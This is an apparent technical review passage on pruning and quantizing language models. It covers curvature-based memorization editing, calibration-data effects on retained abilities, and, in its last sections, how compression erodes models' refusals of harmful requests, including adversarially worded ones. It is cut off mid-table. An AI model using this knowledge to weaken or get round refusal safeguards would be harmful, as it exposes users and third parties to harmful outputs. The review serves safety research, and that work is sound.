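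Merullo and colleagues reconcile the two findings by proposing that the sharp directions of individual examples point in different ways and "largely cancel in the average". But Fisher information cannot cancel in this way. If Fₙ is the Fisher matrix for example n, then the curvature in any direction d is

dᵀFd = (1/N) Σₙ dᵀFₙd,

and no term in this sum is negative, because each one is a mean square. Gradients of opposite sign cancel when we average them before squaring, but here the squaring comes first.

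Averaging over examples dilutes the curvature of a direction that stores only one of them. If a direction has a curvature of 100 for one example out of 10,000 and zero for the rest, its average curvature is 0.01. A direction that every example uses with a curvature of 1 has an average of 1. The first direction is therefore 100 times flatter on average, even though it is 100 times sharper for the example it stores. Goodfire's article gives this version of the explanation, describing flat directions as those in which a change affects the loss on very few examples.

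K-FAC underestimates the curvature of rare directions because it counts their rarity twice. Suppose a fraction p of tokens uses an input direction with strength a and an output direction with gradient b, and no other token uses either. The true curvature of the pair is pa²b². K-FAC multiplies pa² from A by pb² from G, which gives p²a²b². In the example above, with a²b² = 100 and p = 1/10,000, K-FAC gives 0.000001 instead of 0.01. This error sharpens the separation between rare and shared components, but it lowers the estimates for rare skills as much as those for rare memories.

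The two explanations predict different effects of repetition. If the problem were cancellation, repeating a passage with other examples in between might not raise its curvature. Under dilution, 100 copies of the memorized example among the 10,000 would raise its curvature from 0.01 to 1, equal to that of the shared direction. The edit should then leave memorized text intact if it is common. Some sample outputs fit this prediction. The edited 7B model still continued the preamble to the United States Constitution correctly, but it changed the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter novel.

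### Tests with the exact Fisher matrix

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the idea without K-FAC. They trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could learn only by memorizing. For one layer at a time, they computed the exact Fisher matrix and kept only the part of that layer's weights that lay along the top eigenvectors. In the first layer, about 45 eigenvectors were enough for nearly full accuracy on real photographs, while accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30%, so the separation is not just a product of K-FAC's approximation. But in the last layer, both accuracies rose together and no cutoff separated them.

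They also measured how many examples contribute to the curvature along each eigenvector. Curvature along the top eigenvectors came mostly from real photographs, and curvature along the bottom ones came mostly from noise images, as expected from dilution. This pattern disappeared in a second network, trained with wrong labels on 10% of real photographs, where the mislabelled images contributed the same share of the curvature from the top eigenvectors to the bottom ones.

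Keeping only the top eigenvectors could still stop that second network from reproducing some of the wrong labels, but the result depended on the data used to compute the Fisher matrix, F. When Bernstein and colleagues combined all the layers, the memorized labels separated from the real task only if they had computed F from correctly labelled images rather than the full training set. Someone who wants to remove unknown errors may therefore need to know which data are clean.

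Another of their results complicates the idea that each memory has one direction. They deleted the top nine eigenvectors of a single noise image's Fisher matrix from the network's weights, and accuracy on the whole set of noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%. When they instead deleted the top nine directions of a real photograph, accuracy on the training photographs was 99.8%. The memories of noise images evidently overlap, even though the images are unrelated.

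Bernstein and colleagues also give a reason why such edits damage useful knowledge. In their linear model, some input features carry information about the answer, while d others are pure noise with variance 1. With n examples and r informative features, an informative feature stands out from the noise only if its variance exceeds about

1 + √(d/(n − r)).

With d = 100 and n − r = 400, the threshold is 1.5. A useful feature with variance 1.3 mixes with the noise, so deleting the weakest directions removes part of it too. The model predicts best when it keeps every direction if few labels are wrong, but an intermediate number if many are. Infrequent facts in a language model could be weak but useful features like this one.

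### Curvature without the size of the coefficient

Merullo and colleagues rank components by λᵢμⱼ alone, although setting a coefficient Cᵢⱼ to zero should raise the loss by about ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ². Their edit can therefore delete a component whose removal is predicted to raise the loss more than removing one it keeps. Ranking parameters by F and by θ²F in pruning differs in the same way.

In *EigenDamage*, Wang, Grosse and colleagues (2019) had already pruned networks in the same basis, but included the squared coefficient. They chose this basis because weights interact less in it. In one of their examples, two of three weights are almost interchangeable, and the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula predicts that deleting both will raise the loss by 0.02. The actual increase is 1.99, because the prediction adds two separate estimates, each of which assumes that the other weight remains to compensate. The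 diagonal formula is more reliable in a basis where such pairs are rare. EigenDamage shrank one image network to a tenth of its size with negligible loss of accuracy.

The squared coefficient belongs in the score for compression, but leaving it out may help when the goal is to remove memories. A network that stores a passage in a rarely used direction may need a large coefficient there, and including Cᵢⱼ² in the score would tend to preserve it. Merullo and colleagues did not compare the two scores. The comparison needs no new statistics, and it would show whether their edit works because it finds rarely used directions or because it deletes so much. Their ranking also depends on the units of the inputs and outputs, as K-FAC eigenvalue products generally do.

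### Grouping components into mechanisms

Interpretability researchers also want to divide a network into mechanisms, meaning sets of weights that carry out one operation together. Eigenvectors are poorly suited to this because they are always perpendicular and never outnumber the dimensions, whereas superposed features outnumber the dimensions and so cannot all be perpendicular. *Parameter decomposition* instead trains a set of rank-one matrices, called components, to add up to the original weights. A weight matrix can have more components than dimensions, and training favours sets in which only a few are needed for each input.

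Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 components were in use overall, but only 205 on an average token. A small auxiliary network estimates each component's *causal importance* on each token, from 0 if deleting the component there should leave the output unchanged to 1 if the component must be kept in full to preserve the output.

A mechanism can include several components from different layers, so researchers need a way to decide which ones belong together. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* compared ten measures of similarity between components. The main tests used 20 decompositions of small networks whose mechanisms are known. Fifteen came from the method introduced in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), and five from its successor, the method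 used on the language model.

Mayner predicted that a Fisher measure, which compares components by their output gradients, would beat *co-activation*, which records how often two components are important on the same input. Instead, co-activation did better. In the table, agreement with the known mechanisms is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. Pair discrimination is the probability that two components from the same mechanism score as more similar than two from different mechanisms, so 0.5 is chance.

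| Similarity measure | Agreement, 20 decompositions | Pair discrimination, 20 decompositions | Agreement, 27 planted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-activation | 0.992 | 0.997 | −0.002 |
| K-FAC | 0.248 | 0.942 | 0.314 |
| Fisher | −0.012 | 0.422 | 0.361 |

K-FAC discriminated well between individual pairs, but the groups built from its scores were mostly wrong. Its average combines a score of 0.800 on the five newer decompositions with weak scores on the other fifteen. Fisher similarity did no better than shuffled data on any of them.

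Co-activation may have had an advantage in this test. In the multilayer networks, two components counted as one mechanism if they handled the same input feature. Such components should be important on the same inputs, which is what co-activation measures.

The planted cases are artificial decompositions with known groups. Fisher similarity did best of the three there, but co-activation carried no usable information. The version of co-activation that records importance only as yes or no had a pair discrimination of 0.474, below the 0.60 that Mayner had set as the minimum for a working baseline. The result shows that Fisher similarity can find some groups without co-activation's help, but not that it beats a working version of co-activation.

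In a further set of constructed examples, co-activation's agreement was 0.484 higher than Fisher similarity's when components had unrelated triggers but the same effect on the output. Fisher similarity is based on outputs, so it merges such components even though the network uses them on different occasions. Over the whole set, Fisher similarity's agreement was 0.161 higher, but the 95% interval (−0.026 to 0.336) includes zero.

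Mayner then tested the groups in the 67-million-parameter language model, whose true mechanisms are unknown. The test was whether groups could be switched off with little change to the model's predictions, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence over a range of compression levels. With 1,024 groups, co-activation changed the predictions least. Compared with co-activation, K-FAC scored 0.0109 worse and Fisher 0.0113 worse, while a control that ignored the direction of the gradients scored only 0.0070 worse.

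The groups also differed in how well they isolated particular behaviours. For example, the model should complete "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to" with "her". Activating only the groups chosen with co-activation restored 99.9% of the lost log-probability of that word, compared with 0.1% for K-FAC. But deleting the co-activation groups also disturbed unrelated text more. Both results could occur if those groups contained more of the widely used weights, so these tests don't show that co-activation found cleaner mechanisms than K-FAC did.

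### What co-activation records

Suppose two components of a layer read inputs x₁ and x₂. Each input is randomly 1 or −1 on 1% of tokens and zero on the rest. In one network the two inputs are always active on the same tokens, and in another they never are. Both networks have the same matrix A, because each input has a mean square of 0.01 and the mean of x₁x₂ is zero. That mean is zero in the first network because the signs are independent, and in the second because at least one input is zero on every token. But if each component is important whenever its input is active, both are important together on 1% of tokens in the first network and on none in the second.

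(The products x₁x₂ really do cancel here. Off-diagonal entries of a second moment can be negative, unlike the curvature along a single direction.)

Co-activation is itself a kind of second moment. Bushnaq and colleagues compute it as

sᵢⱼ = Σₜ gₜᵢgₜⱼ,

where gₜᵢ is the causal importance of component i on token t, rounded to 0 or 1. It differs from A in what goes into the products. The importances take later layers into account, because they depend on whether deleting a component changes the model's output. They are never negative, so joint use cannot cancel. They also let us compare components from different layers, whereas A and G describe one weight matrix at a time, and K-FAC averages the two separately, which loses the record of which activations occurred with which gradients.

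Co-activation can also compensate for dilution. The ratio sᵢⱼ/sᵢᵢ is the share of tokens requiring component i that also require component j. If two components are always required together, the ratio is 1 whether that happens on one token in ten or one in a million, whereas a ranking by average curvature would put the rare pair near the bottom. The estimate still depends on having enough text to include the rare tokens and, like A, it covers only pairs.

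The importances are also much harder to obtain than A and G, because they require training a full decomposition. They are also only estimates. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful combinations of deletions among the components estimated to be unimportant. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats after 20 steps and 25 nats after 160, so some of these components matter in combination.

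## Capabilities lost when the calibration set does not cover them

A direction that the calibration set never uses counts for nothing in a second moment. If a share qₖ of the calibration tokens comes from source k, whose own second moment is Aₖ, the layer's second moment is

A = Σₖ qₖAₖ.

If the calibration set contains no code, an input that is active only on code has a diagonal entry of 0 in A. Wanda then gives every weight on that input a score of zero, however large the weight is.

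SparseGPT also uses A to adjust the surviving weights, and an adjustment fitted to one kind of text can increase the error on another kind beyond what deletion alone would cause. Suppose the earlier pair of weights, both equal to 1, have inputs with a correlation of 0.9 in prose and 0 in code. Deleting the first weight without adjusting the second gives a mean squared error of 1 on both. After calibration on prose, SparseGPT deletes the first weight and raises the second to 1.9, which reduces the error on prose to 0.19 but increases the error on code to 1.81. If the calibration set contains equal amounts of prose and code, the second weight rises only to 1.45, and the errors are 0.39 on prose and 1.20 on code.

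### The early evidence

SparseGPT and Wanda use randomly sampled web text for calibration, and most researchers assumed that the exact choice of text made little difference. In *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, Williams and Aletras (2023) tested this assumption on nine models and four compression methods, using 50 calibration sets, ten from each of five English corpora.

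Scores on single tasks could vary a lot. With ten different samples of C4, after SparseGPT, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, ranged from 66.4% to 73.0%. Averages over all tasks were steadier. Depending on the model, they varied across the 50 sets by 2.4 to 4.8 points with SparseGPT, 0.6 to 2.9 with Wanda, and 0.9 to 1.6 with GPTQ. Williams and Aletras called the variation substantial, but later work cited the averages as evidence that the choice of data has only a modest effect. The tasks Williams and Aletras used mainly tested commonsense reasoning, and none required writing a program or solving a mathematics problem.

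### Four abilities measured separately

Xu and colleagues included those abilities in their 2026 tests. They pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B using calibration sets drawn from 15 public corpora, with 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens per set, and averaged the results over eight random seeds. They also tried a mixture of the same size, with equal shares of general text, commonsense questions, code and mathematics. For each ability, they measured *retention*, the pruned model's score as a percentage of the original's.

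The table shows LLaMA-3.1-8B with 60% of its weights removed. All rows except the first use SparseGPT. MetaMath, like GSM8K, is a collection of mathematics problems.

| Calibration set | General | Commonsense | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (magnitude pruning) | 14.5 | 20.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| C4 | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 40.0 |
| GSM8K | 50.8 | 84.6 | 11.1 | 49.1 | 48.9 |
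| MetaMath | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
| Mixture with extra code | 58.1 | 84.0 | 59.8 | 21.8 | 55.9 |
| Balanced mixture | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 58.8 |

Calibrating on C4 preserves general ability almost as well as calibrating on the balanced mixture, but the model calibrated on C4 can no longer program. MetaMath gives the best average of the 15 single corpora, but its general ability score is 14.5 points lower than C4's.

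The mixture's lead over C4 grew with sparsity, from 4.6 points at 30% to 9.6 at 40%, 17.2 at 50% and 18.8 at 60%. On Qwen2.5-7B it grew from 3.1 points at 30% to 23.9 at 60%, and on the larger LLaMA-3.1-70B it was 13.3 points at 60%. The difference tends to be smaller when pruning is mild. With Wanda at 40% sparsity on the 8B model, the mixture and C4 were within half a point of each other on average, and the mixture kept slightly less programming ability (74.6% against 76.8%).

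When Xu and colleagues removed code from the balanced mixture, code retention fell from 52.3% to 19.9%, while the other abilities changed by less than 3 points. Removing mathematics cut mathematics retention from 37.8% to 18.6%. These results fit the formula for A, but they call for some caution because each of the two reduced scores matches, to two decimals, the paper's score for a different calibration set (MetaMath alone and Wikipedia alone). This may be a coincidence or a copying error.

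The mixture included training problems in the same format as some of the tests, which could explain part of its advantage. On a second set of benchmarks, the mixture kept 64.4% on average and C4 kept 44.4%. The code tests in this set are weak evidence of transfer because they reuse problems from the first set with stricter checks. On the mathematics tests, which are new, the mixture kept 74.2% and C4 kept 55.2%.

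### Separating the effects of sparsity and data

Removing 60% of the weights would damage the model whatever the calibration set. LLaMA-3.1-8B loses 60 points of average retention with C4 and 41 with the balanced mixture, so the choice of C4 accounts for at least 19 of the 60 points, or about a third. On code, the model loses nearly everything with C4 and 40 points with the code-heavy mixture, so at least 59 points depend on the calibration data. These are minimums because an untested corpus might preserve more.

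General retention is 14.5% with magnitude pruning, which uses no calibration data, and 60.7% with SparseGPT calibrated on C4 web text. Code retention is near zero with both. The comparison is imperfect because magnitude pruning also lacks SparseGPT's repair step. Running SparseGPT on random tokens would better isolate the effect of the data.

The choice of calibration data matters more for SparseGPT than for Wanda. On LLaMA-3.1-8B at 60% sparsity, average retention varied by 18.8 points across calibration sets with SparseGPT and by 4.4 with Wanda. At 50% sparsity, C4 gave nearly the same average with both methods (62.1% with SparseGPT and 61.2% with Wanda), but retention still varied by 17.2 points across the real corpora and mixtures with SparseGPT and by only 5.2 with Wanda. Greater damage to Wanda's models therefore can't alone explain their smaller variation. The contrast is weaker on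 Qwen2.5-7B, where the gap between C4 and the mixture at 60% sparsity was 23.9 points with SparseGPT and 13.9 with Wanda.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the repair step explains the difference, since it gives the calibration set a second way to change the weights. Their results with C4 fit this explanation. On all three models at 60% sparsity, SparseGPT preserved more general ability than Wanda but less programming ability. On the 70B model, for example, SparseGPT kept 80.2% of general ability and 30.2% of programming ability, while Wanda kept 76.3% and 37.9%. The example of the two correlated inputs predicts this pattern, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the mechanism directly. One test would be choosing which weights to remove with one corpus and repairing the remaining weights with another.

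### Why averaged benchmarks hid the losses

Code retention ranged from 0.4% to 52.3% across the calibration strategies, but four of these strategies differed by only 2.85 points in commonsense accuracy. An evaluation limited to commonsense questions would have shown almost no effect from the choice of calibration data.

An average over more abilities can still hide a loss in one of them, because gains in others can offset it. With Wanda pruning at 60% sparsity, calibrating on C4, Wikipedia, GSM8K or MetaMath gave average scores between 34.0% and 34.9%, but the scores spanned about 7 points on general ability, 7 on code and 6 on mathematics.

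Gains and losses can cancel out in an average even within one ability. *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) removed 30% of the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B using different calibration sets. On the programming test HumanEval, the model scored 28.1% with C4 and 71.3% with a standard mixture. On MBPP, another programming test, it scored 52.4% with C4 and 14.8% with the mixture. The averages of the two tests, 40.3% with C4 and 43.1% with the mixture, hide these large differences. Calibrating on mathematics alone gave a higher HumanEval score than calibrating on code alone (72.0% against 66.5%), so matching the calibration set to the subject of the test isn't reliable.

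The format of a test can also hide damage. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda and asked it factual questions in several languages. When the model had to write the answer itself, accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. The original model could answer some Swahili questions both with and without a list of options. For 39% of those questions, the pruned model could answer only with the list.

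For such questions, the first token of the correct answer typically ranked third or fourth in the model's predictions, so the knowledge was not entirely gone. Adding one worked example to the prompt narrowed the Swahili gap between the original and pruned models from 23.5 points to 5.5. Xu and colleagues always took the most probable token at each step, so one can't tell from their scores how much of the missing programming ability might be recovered in the same way.

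### Smaller effects under quantization

An unsuitable calibration set should do less damage when weights are rounded than when some are removed, because rounding changes each weight only a little. He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, found effects of a few percentage points at 4 bits. With GPTQ on LLaMA3-8B, calibrating on mathematics questions instead of Wikipedia text raised the mathematics score from 31.2% to 36.9% but lowered the code score from 34.8% to 32.2%. Calibrating on questions about code raised the code score to 39.3% and lowered the mathematics score to 29.8%. Gains with AWQ were similar in size. At 4 bits, C4 preserved code slightly better than the two other general corpora they compared, so the collapse that Xu and colleagues observed is specific to heavier compression.

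In *Calibrating Beyond English*, Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026) quantized Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits and measured perplexity in ten languages. With GPTQ, calibrating on an equal mixture of the ten languages instead of English lowered average perplexity from 21.6 to 18.1. With AWQ, no calibration set lowered it by more than about 0.35 compared with English. They attribute the difference between the methods to GPTQ's use of the inverse of A to adjust weights, which also distinguishes SparseGPT from Wanda.

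However, two languages, isiXhosa and Sotho, account for more than half of GPTQ's average improvement. The models quantized with AWQ also had lower average perplexity than the original model, which is hard to explain as a benefit of rounding. Calibrating in the test language did not always help, since calibrating GPTQ on Swahili made perplexity worse even in Swahili. On a multilingual knowledge test, calibrating on the ten-language mixture gave a score of 50.2% and calibrating on English gave 48.9%, a difference close to the standard error.

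### Languages missing from the corpus

Deleting whole experts causes the clearest losses of a language. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, compressed four models with REAP, a method from *REAP the Experts* (2025). REAP scores an expert by multiplying the size of its output by the weight the router gives it, then averaging over the tokens routed to that expert. This average is not a second moment. Because it covers only those tokens, a rarely used expert can still score highly, but an expert that no calibration token reaches scores zero.

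Removing a quarter of the experts after calibrating on English lowered reading comprehension scores by a median of 1.7 points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. In the worst case, Qwen3-30B's Lithuanian score fell from 89.9% to 22.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while it still answered 93.3% of the English questions correctly.

Calibrating on Lithuanian instead of English raised Lithuanian comprehension by 25.5 points on average across all the pruned models, without significantly lowering English comprehension in any. Differences in subject matter can't explain this, because the gain was even larger (29.7 points) when the English and Lithuanian calibration sets were versions of the same parliamentary debates. At the lower pruning level, REAP kept 90 to 94% of the same experts with either language, so most of the damage came from the few experts that differed. In the last layers,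 55 to 72% of expert selections for Lithuanian text go to just eight experts, compared with 19 to 39% for English, and English calibration removed some of those eight.

Other studies found smaller losses. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) found that English calibration remained competitive in seven languages at moderate levels of expert pruning, though results worsened faster at aggressive levels. In *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* (2024), the multilingual model Aya-23-8B scored nearly the same after Wanda pruning whether the calibration data mixed two, five or seven languages. Rasymas and Kvedaras note that earlier studies of expert pruning mostly covered languages with plenty of training text. Lithuanian makes up 0.17% of a recent web archive, compared with 42.6% for English, so it may depend more on specialized experts.

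### Remedies that change the weighting

A mixture changes the shares qₖ but still produces one matrix A per layer, and raising one share lowers another. When Xu and colleagues raised code's share of the calibration set from a quarter to half, code retention rose from 52.3% to 58.5%, but general retention fell from 59.7% to 52.1% and mathematics retention from 37.8% to 28.1%. Including each ability matters more than the exact proportions, since small departures from equal shares reduced retention by at most 1.5 points on average.

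Including a source in the calibration set also limits the layer's error on that source. By the earlier bound, a source with a quarter of the tokens can have at most four times the layer's average squared error, but the bound sets no limit for a source with no tokens. The engineer therefore has to list in advance the abilities to preserve, and calibration may or may not help those left off the list.

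Self-generated text is useful when suitable corpora are unavailable. An earlier method, Self-Cal, has the original model write its own calibration text without separate prompts for each ability. With this text, LLaMA-3.1-8B had an average retention of 46.7% at 60% sparsity with SparseGPT. Xu and colleagues instead prompted the model separately for general text, commonsense scenarios, programs and mathematics problems, then filtered the results by perplexity and repetition. Their method reached 57.1%, close to the balanced mixture's 58.8%, and on Qwen2.5-7B it beat the mixture by 1.8 points. Separate prompts with random selection instead of filtering reached only 49.2%, so the filtering matters. But the four prompts match the four test categories, and an ability that nobody prompts for can still be missing from the calibration text.

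The low-rank method of Tang and colleagues, which uses text written by the compressed model, also ends with one A and one G per layer. The method of He and colleagues groups samples by their activations and selects the one nearest the centre of each group. This gives uncommon groups more weight but leaves out the most unusual samples within each group. It typically improved scores by at most one or two points over random samples of ordinary text.

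### Choosing components for each prompt

In *Different Prompts, Different Ranks*, Zhu, Mi and colleagues (2026) vary the compressed weights with the input. They had noticed that low-rank compression of LLaMA-7B raised perplexity fairly evenly across most WikiText-2 passages, but caused sharp spikes on a few that the original model handled normally. They also found that the largest components of a weight matrix mattered on every dataset they compared, while the importance of the smaller ones depended heavily on the dataset.

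PARSE, a method from Zhu and colleagues, treats each component of the whitened decomposition as a separate unit. A small linear router scores the components for a given prompt, and the layer uses only the K with the highest scores. The router learns to make the layer's output match the original layer's. To save time, PARSE stores the selections for a set of representative prompts. When a new prompt arrives, it looks up the closest match and uses that selection for the whole answer. Adding PARSE to existing low-rank methods improved average accuracy by up to 10% on LLaMA-7B at a compression ratio of 0.6.

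A component that is useful only for mathematics can now be kept without displacing one needed for prose, which no choice of qₖ allows. This probably requires more memory, because every component that some prompt might need has to remain available.

PARSE still depends on a corpus, however. Its whitening factor comes from the average over one calibration set, and its router learns from C4 which components to select. If a kind of input is missing from both, the router has no examples of which components that input needs. The accuracy tests were all zero-shot reasoning benchmarks and did not cover programming, the ability that C4 protected least in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

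## Safety behaviour after pruning and quantization

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Ordinary web text contains almost no refusals, so a benign calibration set gives them little weight in the activation covariance A. Perplexity is also an average, so it would barely change if the model stopped refusing, and it might not change at all on Wikipedia articles, which contain no refusals.

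These two facts suggest that compressed models refuse fewer harmful requests because the calibration data leave out refusals. If so, refusals should fall while other scores stay about the same, and adding harmful requests to the calibration set should make the drop smaller. Methods that use no calibration data should also reduce refusals no more than methods calibrated on benign data, at least when both do similar damage to general performance.

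### Do refusals fall while quality holds?

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 45 compressed versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, text quality fell by less than 2 points, or rose, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits. The table shows those seven, with quality measured by similarity to reference texts.

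| Model | Method | Change in quality, points | Change in refusals, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

An 8-point rise in quality is hard to attribute to rounding. Kadadekar combined earlier tests of other formats with later tests of AWQ and GPTQ, so a difference in software or prompt format may account for part of the rise.

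The other formats belong to GGUF, a family that people often use to run models on their own computers. With 4-bit GGUF, refusals changed by at most 2.7 points as judged by a language model, compared with 56.8 for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ. This difference is consistent with the hypothesis, because GGUF conversion doesn't require calibration data. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that data, though, because GGUF conversion can use activation statistics and the formats also differ in how they group and scale weights.

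*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) reported milder safety losses. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to 1,067 difficult prompts. A language model judged the answers, and its ratings matched those of human raters 92% of the time.

| Method | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 93.1 | 84.8 |
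| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QUIP#, 4 bits | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QUIP#, 2 bits | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK, which leaves the most influential values unrounded, fully preserved safety on LLaMA but was the worst 4-bit method on Mistral. Human raters also found no loss with QUIK on LLaMA, rating 90.8% of answers safe, compared with 90.6% before quantization. They rated 78.8% safe with 2-bit QUIP#, but about half of that drop came from gibberish and repeated text rather than harmful answers.

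*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect of AWQ on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model complied with 25% of harmful requests before quantization, 36% at 4 bits and 35% at 8 bits, averaged over six ways of sampling its answers. For Gemma-7B-Instruct, the rate rose from 10% to 16% at both precisions, while scores for general helpfulness barely changed. Rounding steps are about 16 times finer at 8 bits than at 4, so rounding error alone should have done far less damage at 8 bits, and something else in the procedure may have contributed.

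### Calibration with refusals, without them, and with no data

*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) provides the most direct test of the hypothesis. The study used Wanda to remove half the weights of two chat models, with two alternative calibration sets. One contained harmful requests that a model had refused, together with the refusals, and the other contained ordinary instructions, with safety-related prompts filtered out. The control was magnitude pruning on Llama 2, which needs no calibration data. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that the model did not refuse, first in plain form and then with added text meant to provoke compliance.

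| Model | Compression | Plain requests | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 16 | 9 |
| Llama 2 7B | Wanda, refusals | 17 | 13 |
| Llama 2 7B | Wanda, benign text | 17 | 24 |
| Llama 2 7B | Magnitude, no data | 60 | 35 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Wanda, refusals | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Wanda, benign text | 4 | 13 |

On adversarial requests, calibrating on refusals prevented about three quarters of the increase that benign calibration caused. This fits the hypothesis, but the calibration and test requests came from the same collection, so the benefit may be smaller on other kinds of harmful requests. On plain requests, benign calibration did not measurably harm Llama 2, and the 3-point difference on Llama 3 is weak evidence of an effect with only 100 requests.

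The control result is evidence against the hypothesis. Magnitude pruning, which uses no data, reduced refusals far more than pruning with benign data did, so calibrating even on text without refusals seems to help preserve much of what a model needs to refuse. But magnitude pruning also does more general damage, and Chhabra and Khalili counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as compliance, which would include gibberish. A fairer control would prune each model until general performance had fallen by the same amount, then compare refusals.

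They also looked for the cause inside the compressed models, and in all those they examined, a single direction in activation space still controlled refusal. Pruning often changed the layer or token position where this direction was clearest, while quantization did not, and they link this change to the loss of safety. The link is weak, since this location also changed in the Llama 2 model calibrated on refusals, which refused plain requests about as often as the original. Kadadekar likewise found the direction nearly unchanged in every quantized model tested, including those that had lost most of their refusals, so keeping the direction doesn't guarantee that a model keeps refusing.

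### Giving harmful requests more weight

*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that protects refusals by using separate activation statistics for harmful prompts. It builds on probe pruning, which decides which inputs to remove for each new batch of prompts. The method stores the total squared activation of each input on general text, benign prompts and harmful prompts. When a new batch resembles the harmful prompts more than the benign ones, the method first keeps the inputs that were most active on harmful prompts, up to 30% of the total. It then chooses the other inputs to keep by the usual score, which combines weights and activations as Wanda does.

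With 30% of the inputs removed from the prunable layers of Llama-2-7B-chat, the model refused 57% of test prompts when pruning used separate statistics. It refused 38% under ordinary probe pruning, which relied on general text, and 32% under random pruning, which again did slightly worse. Separate statistics avoid the dilution that occurs in a single average, but they take effect only when prompts look harmful, so a harmful prompt that resembles ordinary text gets no extra protection. Some of the paper's other figures differ between its text and its table, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

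*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to try to restore refusals that a model lost during fine-tuning for a new task. The method learns how to scale and clip numbers before rounding them to 8 bits. It tries to preserve each layer's output on benign prompts. On harmful prompts, it pushes the activations away from the region that benign prompts occupy, using a boundary fitted to the model before fine-tuning.

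With 150 harmful and 50 benign calibration prompts, the rate of harmful answers from a fine-tuned Llama 2 fell from 44.2% to 8.7%, while its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell only from 48.3% to 47.8%. When harmful prompts made up half the calibration data instead of three quarters, the rate of harmful answers was 15.8%. When they made up all of it, the model produced incoherent text.

The trend fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the calibration text. This method uses a separate objective for harmful samples, so raising their share also gives that objective more influence. A test of the text alone would use the ordinary reconstruction objective for every sample.

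Tan and colleagues also show how a broken model can appear safe. When they rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, only 2.9% of answers were harmful, but the MMLU score dropped to 28.4%, near the 25% expected from guessing. Chhabra and Khalili's test would have counted the model's incoherent answers as compliance. Safety scores for heavily compressed models therefore need a separate check that the answers make sense.

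### Changing the objective but not the text

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, place the blame on the objective. They argue that reconstruction error gives no signal about alignment, because it treats all deviations from the original output alike. Their method uses 128 samples of Wikipedia text and no safety data. It adjusts the scaling and rotation of each layer before rounding, so as to minimize

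L = D(p_FT‖p_Q) − 0.75 · D(p_PT‖p_Q).

Here p_Q is the quantized model's next-token distribution, p_FT is the chat model's, and p_PT is that of the same model before instruction and safety training. The first term covers the 500 most likely tokens under p_FT. The second covers the 500 tokens on which p_FT and p_PT differ most, and it pushes p_Q away from p_PT.

Suppose the chat model begins an answer with "Sorry" with probability 0.9 and "Sure" with probability 0.1, and the earlier model has these probabilities reversed. An exact copy of the chat model gives L = −1.32, while a model that begins with "Sorry" with probability 0.99 gives a lower loss, L = −2.72. The loss can therefore be lower for a model that overshoots the chat model than for an exact copy. Wee and colleagues state that an exact copy is optimal when both terms have equal weight, but in this example the copy then gives −1.76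 and the other model gives −3.68. The overshoot may explain why perplexity exploded at equal weight in versions that chose the tokens differently.

They rounded both weights and activations of LLaMA-3.1-8B to 4 bits and measured safety with SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test.

| Method | Perplexity | SafetyBench, % |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, no compression | 7.23 | 62.6 |
| GPTQ | 60.80 | 36.6 |
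| QuaRot | 8.81 | 54.8 |
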